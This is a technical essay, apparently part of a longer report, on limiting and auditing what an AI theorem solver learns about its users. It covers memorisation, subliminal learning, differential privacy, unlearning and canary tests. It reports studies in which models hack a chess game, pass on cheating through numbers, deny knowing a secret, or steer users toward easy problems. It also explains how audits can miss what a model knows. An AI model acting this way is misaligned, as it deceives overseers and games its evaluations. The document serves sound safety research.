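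At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can memorise 28.8 billion bits. The institute sends about 40 million bits of text a year, so the model could hold 720 years of it. The true limit could be higher, because training may not find the best way to use the weights. A guaranteed limit has to count every bit in the file, which comes to 128 billion at 16 bits per parameter. A model that couldn't memorise a year of the institute's problems would have fewer than about 11 million parameters, and would probably be bad at mathematics.

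Making the solver smaller might not limit what it learns about people. Morris and colleagues measured what a model retains about particular examples separately from generalisation, which is what it learns about the process that produced them. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised examples until their capacity was full, then began to learn reusable patterns. A human model consists largely of such patterns, so a solver too small to remember individual problems may still have ample room to learn the habits of the people who wrote them.

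### Facts that no single example contains

A model can sometimes work out a secret that no single training example reveals, so deleting every record that states it may not keep it out of the weights. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. After training on about 5,000 examples for each place, the model was asked which city each name stood for. It gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56 per cent of the time, without writing out any reasoning.

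This result doesn't carry over directly to a blind solver, which has no information about Paris. In another test, which needed no knowledge of the world, the researchers trained models on single tosses of a coin that landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The researchers could tell which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5, using the probabilities each version gave when asked about the coin's bias. The models were often wrong about the exact bias, and they did poorly on a harder task in which nothing in the data had a name.

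GPT-3.5 did worse when it read up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when it was trained on them. Limiting the length of an episode may therefore do little good if developers later train on all the episodes together.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options. Some of these models then described themselves as risky, although no training example had called them that. Verdicts on answers are similar data, so a solver retrained on the proofs that staff kept might also come to represent the rule behind their choices.

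### Traits hidden in numbers

Removing everything that looks human from the retraining data is also only a partial solution. In subliminal learning, one model (the student) trains on the output of another (the teacher) and picks up a trait that the output doesn't mention. In the original experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

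Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried this with cheating in *Beyond Owls*. Their models played chess against a program so strong that they could win only by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the pieces' positions. The researchers altered a teacher's internal activity until it tried to cheat in every game, then had it write 100,000 sequences of numbers. Students trained on these numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the model they started from. Students trained on numbers from unaltered or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent.

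A conditional habit also passed from teacher to student. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5 per cent of the prompts with women's names and none of those with men's.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched how often each number appeared but were otherwise unrelated to the teacher's sequences. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer of a preference in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. So how often the teacher uses each number carries part of the trait, and no filter for meaning would remove that signal.

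Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on the size of the adapter, needs matching prompts, and disappears when training changes all of a model's weights. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with none, not far above the original 8.9. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

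For a solver, the most important condition for transfer is probably how closely the teacher and student are related. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia tests, 97 per cent of students that started from the same model as their teacher showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19 per cent of students showed a preference that strong, and the median gain was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found weaker transfer between different models.

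A language model that writes practice theorems for an unrelated blind solver may therefore pass on little. But developers commonly train a system on its own best answers, which makes the teacher and student nearly the same model. Suppose one version of the solver has learned from verdicts to produce what staff approve of. If its proofs stay in the training data, a later version might acquire the same tendency, even if developers delete every verdict and retrain from clean weights. Nobody seems to have tested this with proofs. A proof has to satisfy a checker, so the solver has less freedom than it would in writing a list of arbitrary numbers, but it still has many choices of lemma, order and notation.

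### Whether retraining can be made safe

The simplest remedy is never to train the solver on data from its use. If developers fix the weights before the first query, the weights contain no information about the queries, and the bound on memory applies again. The solver then can't improve from its work for the institute, though developers can still train it on program-generated problems.

Another remedy is differential privacy. The usual method, DP-SGD, works out how each training example would change the weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At that level, an observer who started at even odds could become at most 88 per cent sure whether a given sequence was in the data.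 The model answered 11 per cent of a set of general knowledge questions correctly, against 40 per cent for a comparable model without the protection. Overall, it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

In the VaultGemma report's test, researchers gave the model the openings of about a million training passages, and it reproduced none of the continuations. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that appear at least five times in a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained in a similar way but without the protection.

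This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in the announcement *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially can't provide a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but generally can provide one that occurs in many. Nearly every record the institute produces shows that the senders work by day. Sinha and McKenna suggest protecting each user's data as a whole where developers can tell which data belong to whom. If a solver serves a thousand institutes, its developers could protect each institute this way and the solver could still learn what they have in common. If it serves only one, a small ε for the whole institute would leave the solver almost the same as before, so retraining it would be pointless.

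Private training protects rare details much better. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the training data of four small models, each between one and fifty times. After ordinary training, two of the models leaked at least half of the details that had appeared ten times. After private training with an ε of 5, none of the four leaked any, even those that had appeared fifty times. Capping the changes without adding noise only raised the number of repetitions needed for details to leak. The formal guarantee is almost worthless at fifty repetitions, so the protection against these particular attacks was much better than it implied.

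The noise also hides things that developers want the model to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) took a model whose original training data contained nothing from after 2020, trained it on Wikipedia articles about newer AI products and had it write articles on the same subjects. After ordinary training, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct. This fell to 33.8 per cent with an ε of 16 and to 31.6 per cent with an ε of 8, slightly below the 32.9 per cent it scored before any training on the articles. Where the model lacked facts, it made false statements. A solver's false statements would matter less, because a proof checker would reject them, but its success rate would fall, because this kind of training hides a useful trick that appears in only one proof just as it hides a private detail.

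Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. Restoring weights saved before the retraining is certain to work, but it also discards everything useful that the solver learned from it. Most other methods adjust the weights until the model stops giving certain answers, which often leaves the knowledge in place. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had been through unlearning and retrained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models recovered 88 per cent of their earlier accuracy on other forgotten facts that nobody could have guessed from the first set. An institute that kept retraining its solver on similar problems might accidentally undo the unlearning. Unlearning also requires somebody to specify what the solver should forget, which is easier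 for a phone number than for a habit spread over thousands of problems.

### What the main companies do

Commercial chatbots have been moving away from statelessness. OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations since April 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic and Google each had a web page about importing memory into their chatbots. Yang and colleagues cite both pages.

Policies on training differ mainly between consumers and businesses. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats. It set retention at up to five years for those who agreed and left it at 30 days for those who did not. That same month Google introduced temporary chats for Gemini, which it said it would keep for up to 72 hours and not use for training. Since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on data that businesses send through its API unless they opt in. Companies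 revise these terms often, so an institute should rely on its own contract rather than a general policy.

Retention and training create different risks. Stored logs mainly help an outsider who obtains them, and they affect the solver only if someone feeds them back to it. A company could keep every problem for five years without the solver learning anything from them. It could also train on a day's problems and delete them that night, and their effects would remain in the weights.

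### Incentives that reach across episodes

Even if a solver forgets, its answers can still influence the people who send the next problems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by learning to predict its current users better, or by changing who its users are or what they like so that they become easier to predict. The paper calls the incentive to change the users hidden if the system behaves as though it didn't exist. A change in the training method can cause the system to start acting on that incentive, even if nobody intended it.

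A solver's answers can also affect whether staff pose an easy or a hard problem next. If developers score each episode separately, an answer gets no credit for leading to an easier problem. But if they compare eight versions by the share of problems each solves in a year, they favour any version whose answers happen to steer staff towards easy questions. This can happen even if no version remembers past episodes or plans ahead, because staff respond to earlier answers when they choose new problems, and developers select versions by their results over the whole year.

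Krueger and colleagues found they could reduce the problem by moving systems between groups of users during training, so that a system doesn't encounter the effects of its own earlier actions. The institute could do much the same when it compares versions by never sending a follow-up to the version that wrote the previous answer.

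## Testing a solver and working through one year's use

An institute that erases its solver's memory and controls its retraining still has to check that these measures work. The obvious check is to measure how much information the solver holds about people, but it is hard to say what that would involve.

### The missing comparison

Mutual information with "what people are like" can't serve here, because nobody can retrain the solver in worlds where people differ.

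The discussion of Christiano's doubts about keeping an AI ignorant includes a possible substitute, in which a second system, called the adversary, reads the solver's internal states and tries to answer questions about people. If it fails, the states presumably hold little information about people. But developers have to train the adversary to answer such questions, and it may learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the solver. They could limit its time or computing power to prevent this, but the solver might then hold its knowledge in a form the weaker adversary can't read.

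Deeb and Roger solved part of this problem in work on unlearning. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the fact been different. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, Y the fact, θ the original weights and U the unlearning procedure. They couldn't repeat the original training with different facts either, so they retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others.

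The method needs facts that are independent of one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, but facts about people rarely are. A system that has just learned that people sleep can infer that they also get tired, so a tester can't tell whether it already had that second fact or just inferred it.

### Planting secrets by coin toss

A canary is a random artificial secret that testers plant in the query stream to see whether they can recover it from the solver. It avoids both difficulties because testers choose it at random, so the choice could come out differently next time and no adversary can know it beforehand. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) used canaries to measure unintended memorisation in neural networks, including the one behind Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the next words of an email.

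To test the timing channel, for example, the institute's software could invent 100 mathematical definitions and toss a coin for each. It would send problems that use a definition in the morning if the coin landed heads and in the afternoon if it landed tails. Some weeks later, testers would try to work out each toss from the solver's behaviour or internal states.

If the solver has kept nothing, each guess has an even chance of being right. Testers would then get 65 or more of 100 guesses right in about one test in 570, so a score of 65 is strong evidence of a leak. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) treats each canary as one bit sent through a noisy channel, which lets testers convert accuracy to bits. A guess that is wrong 35 per cent of the time leaves 0.93 bits of uncertainty about the coin flip, so it carries about 0.07 bits per secret.

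A hundred canaries give only a rough estimate. With 65 correct guesses, the true accuracy could be as low as 56 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence, which means a leak of about 0.01 bits per secret. With 50 correct, it could be as high as 58.6 per cent, or 0.02 bits. Even if testers get half of their guesses right, they need about 200 canaries to rule out a leak of 0.01 bits per secret, and about 2,000 to rule out 0.001.

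Auditors of private training once had to train a system hundreds of times to gather enough evidence. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed that a single run with many independent canaries can be enough. A coin flip decides whether each canary goes into the training data. The auditor then guesses which ones went in, and may skip doubtful ones. If the training is ε-differentially private, the number of correct guesses is no higher, statistically, than if each were right with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). A high score is therefore statistical evidence that ε is above some minimum. If 65 of 100 guesses are right, that minimum is about 0.25. In one test on an image classifier, the audit showed that ε was at least 1.8, while the mathematical proof guaranteed that it was at most 4.

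So a canary test gives only a lower bound on the leakage, and an upper bound has to come from a proof or a count. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, the proof or the software has a mistake.

### Canaries for other channels

Testers can plant canaries in feedback too. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) wanted to detect whether a company had used customers' private documents in reinforcement learning. They argue that this training changes a model's style more than its store of facts, so tests for memorised text miss it. They put rare markers in some documents and gave better ratings to answers that combined the marker with an odd stylistic habit, such as a string of emojis. They then trained 100 models, half of them with access to the documents. When 1 per cent of the training examples contained canaries, the test caught 67 per cent of the models that had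 used the documents, with a 10 per cent false alarm rate. With so few models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 33 to 77 per cent.

The institute could run a similar test with artificial preferences. For each of several invented symbols, it would flip a coin to decide whether the software favors proofs by induction or by contradiction. If the retrained solver favors the assigned type of proof for more symbols than chance would explain, it has learned a preference from accepted and rejected answers, and it could learn the staff's real preferences the same way.

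To check working memory, testers can adapt *ContextLeak* (2025), which plants a canary in a model's prompt and asks for one answer if the canary is present and another if it is absent. A solver that still reacts to a canary from an earlier episode has a memory that the software failed to erase.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, added a control group. They planted 3,000 canaries in a set of emails and kept back 3,000 more of the same kind. They then gave the trained model the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next ten. Its success rate on the canaries it had never seen showed how often it could guess correctly. They also trained a second model on text the first had written, and could still detect the original canaries in the second model. Developers who retrain a solver on its own proofs could use this test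 to check what the proofs pass on.

### Why the placing of a canary matters

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, show how easily a canary test can mislead. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions and to end some of its answers with a four-digit code. Afterwards they ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how likely the model found them. If the true code came in place r, its exposure was

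log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r,

which is 13.3 bits for first place and 6.6 for hundredth.

When the customer's question contained the code, the model learned to copy it. The code's median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances in training once the researchers hid it. When the training questions left out the code, so that the model had to produce it from the rest of the context, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

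The median exposure of codes that appeared four times also depended on the other canaries. It was 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times, and 13.3 bits when some of the others appeared more often. In a smaller model, moving eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.3 bits to 6.8. When the learning rate fell during training, late canaries could instead leave the weakest traces.

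A canary in the text of a problem may give false reassurance, because the solver can read it there and doesn't need to remember it. A solver trained on which proofs staff keep has to predict those choices, because they aren't in the text. Canaries that imitate those choices should also be left out of the text.

### What a clean result leaves open

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) identifies three kinds of leak that a single run tends to miss, even with well-placed canaries. A solver might remember one coin out of 100 perfectly and nothing about the rest, so testers who must guess every coin get 50.5 right on average. It might remember all 100, but only in one training run out of 100, so the other 99 tests find nothing. Or it might remember only whether the number of heads was odd or even, which is a whole bit of information but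 doesn't help anyone guess a single coin unless they already know the other 99.

The third case gets more likely as testers add canaries, because the traces of different canaries can mix. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) tries to find canaries whose traces don't mix, starting from estimates of how strongly each training example affects the model.

A larger gap in the test is that it doesn't measure general knowledge of people. A coin toss about an invented definition has no use outside the test, while a habit such as working by day shows up in thousands of problems and helps predict the next one. The solver might retain none of the canaries and still learn the habit. Similarly, private training hid planted telephone numbers but let through facts that many records shared. Mitchell and colleagues call a good result in such an audit a "necessary but often insufficient condition" for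 calling a model private.

Testers can also fail to draw out what the solver knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that all suited a user of one gender, without stating which, and trained it to deny knowing. The model then answered new questions as if it knew the user's gender, but denied knowing it when asked. The researchers got better results by writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model finish it. But they knew what sort of secret to look for and shared a language with the model, and testers of a blind solver may have neither advantage.

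The result of a test also depends on the tester's ability. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, because data that look random to one observer may look orderly to another. If the solver is the better mathematician, its testers may see only noise in a state that the solver can use.

### A year's ceilings

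Canaries give only a lower bound, so the auditor needs another way to get an upper bound. The simplest is to count every stream the solver could have told apart.

Suppose a larger institute sends 20 problems a day for 250 days, or 5,000 in a year. Its software rewrites each problem in one of 2²⁰ (about a million) standard forms. The solver receives the minute at which each problem arrives in an eight-hour day, and no two arrive in the same minute. The solver returns eight answers to each problem, and staff keep one or none.

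- Each problem can carry 20 bits, so the ordered list of problems can carry 100,000.
- There are 480 minutes in the day, and the choice of 20 of them can carry 116.5 bits, or 29,120 in a year.
- Each choice among eight answers, with the option of refusing them all, can carry 3.17 bits, or 15,850 in a year.

The total is 144,970 bits. Separate channels can reveal more together than apart, but adding their bits is safe here because the sum is the logarithm of the number of possible combinations of problems, times and choices.

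The figure is this low mainly because staff use standard forms. If they sent free text of 2,000 characters instead, the problems alone could carry 80 million bits.

Now the institute applies its countermeasures one at a time.

| Measure | Bits removed | Ceiling afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 144,970 |
| Fixed nightly batches | 29,120 | 115,850 |
| Shuffling each batch | 15,269 | 100,581 |
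| Withholding feedback | 15,850 | 84,731 |

Shuffling each batch removes the 61 bits that the order of its problems can convey, out of the 100,000 bits counted for the problems. Withholding feedback removes all the information that feedback would convey only if staff's choices of answers are also kept out of retraining. A follow-up problem may still show which answer staff used, but the ceiling already covers anything the problems can convey.

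The first row of savings also depends on the calendar. Letting staff choose which 250 days of the year to work could carry another 324 bits. Fixing the calendar in advance removes those bits, although the solver may still detect a weekly rest if it can tell the dates. Sending 14 problems every night of the year would hide the weekends but would require 110 fillers.

Full erasure after every problem changes the result far more than the other measures do. It lowers the solver's ceiling to 20 bits per episode, and that ceiling doesn't grow over the year. For an outsider with the logs, the ceiling is still 84,731 bits.

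### Why the ceiling settles so little

Suppose the institute is secretly pursuing one of 1,024 equally likely research programmes. Identifying which one takes 10 bits of information. The most the outsider could learn is more than 8,000 times that amount, and even a single problem can carry 20 bits, twice what is needed. These limits don't establish whether the problems actually reveal the programme.

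For that, the auditor needs to know how much an average query reveals about this secret. Suppose it is 0.01 bits, given everything the observer has already seen. By Fano's inequality, an observer needs at least 8 bits to guess the secret correctly 90 per cent of the time. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, divide such a minimum by the leakage per query to get the fewest queries that could be enough. Here that is 8/0.01 = 800 queries, which the institute sends in 40 working days.

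| Bits per query about the programme | Fewest queries for 90 per cent accuracy | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 40 |
| 0.0016 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 0.001 | 8,000 | 400 |

The ceiling is the same in every row. At 0.1 bits the guarantee ends within a week, and at 0.001 bits it lasts beyond the year. The dividing line for this institute is 0.0016 bits, and the auditor's conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the true figure is above or below that.

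Even in the last row, at 0.001 bits per query, a year's problems leak up to 5 bits, and Fano's inequality then allows an observer to be right about the secret up to 60 per cent of the time. The rows give minimum times, so at 0.01 bits per query the guarantee ends on day 40, though an observer may not have learned the secret by then.

Batching, shuffling and withholding feedback cut the ceiling by 42 per cent, but they may not have changed the 0.01 at all. If all the information about the programme is in the choice of problems, the bits they removed contained none of it.

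A small average leak can also include a few large ones. If one problem in 1,000 names the programme outright and the others reveal nothing, the first query leaks 0.01 bits on average. The institute would send about five such problems in a year, and even a solver that retains nothing between episodes would have the programme's name during those five.

Erasure is better at limiting what a solver learns when the evidence is weak and steady. Suppose a solver starts out thinking that yes and no are equally likely answers to a question such as whether the senders rest at night. If each query gives it 0.01 bits of evidence, a solver with a memory could be 90 per cent accurate after as few as 54 queries, on the third day. A solver that starts afresh with each problem can't be right more than about 56 per cent of the time, however many years it works.

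No published study seems to have measured the leakage per query for a stream of formal problems. To estimate it, an institute could have staff choose between two invented research programmes by coin toss and write a problem for the chosen one. An analyst who sees only that problem would then guess which programme it came from. Leakage of 0.0016 bits corresponds to an accuracy of 52.4 per cent. To rule out higher leakage, the institute would need about 1,200 independent trials, even if exactly half of the guesses were right. The result would hold only for that pair of programmes and an analyst of that ability, and programmes in different fields might be easier to tell apart. It would still be better evidence than the figure of 0.01 used here, which was chosen for convenience.

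### A checklist for the auditor

The auditor should record:

- the secret, its possible values, and how likely each one was beforehand;
- who the observer is and everything that observer can see;
- the number of queries, and how many forms, times and responses the observer can distinguish, before and after each countermeasure;
- everything that survives an episode, including weights, caches, libraries and old answers that staff paste into new problems;
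- where feedback goes, including any use of it in retraining or in choosing between versions;
- how testers drew the canaries, where, when and how often they planted them, and how many guesses they made, passed on and got right, with the same figures for the controls;
- the estimated leakage per query, with its margin of error and the method behind it.

The report on the audit should also state whether it assumes that:

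- the list of channels is complete;
- the estimate of leakage per query holds after any earlier queries and any answers the solver might give;
- the canaries resemble the real secret in where they appear and how often;
- the testers can extract whatever the solver can use;
- an average is good enough, or a single revealing query would already count as a failure;
- the secret matters only for a fixed period, and how long that is.
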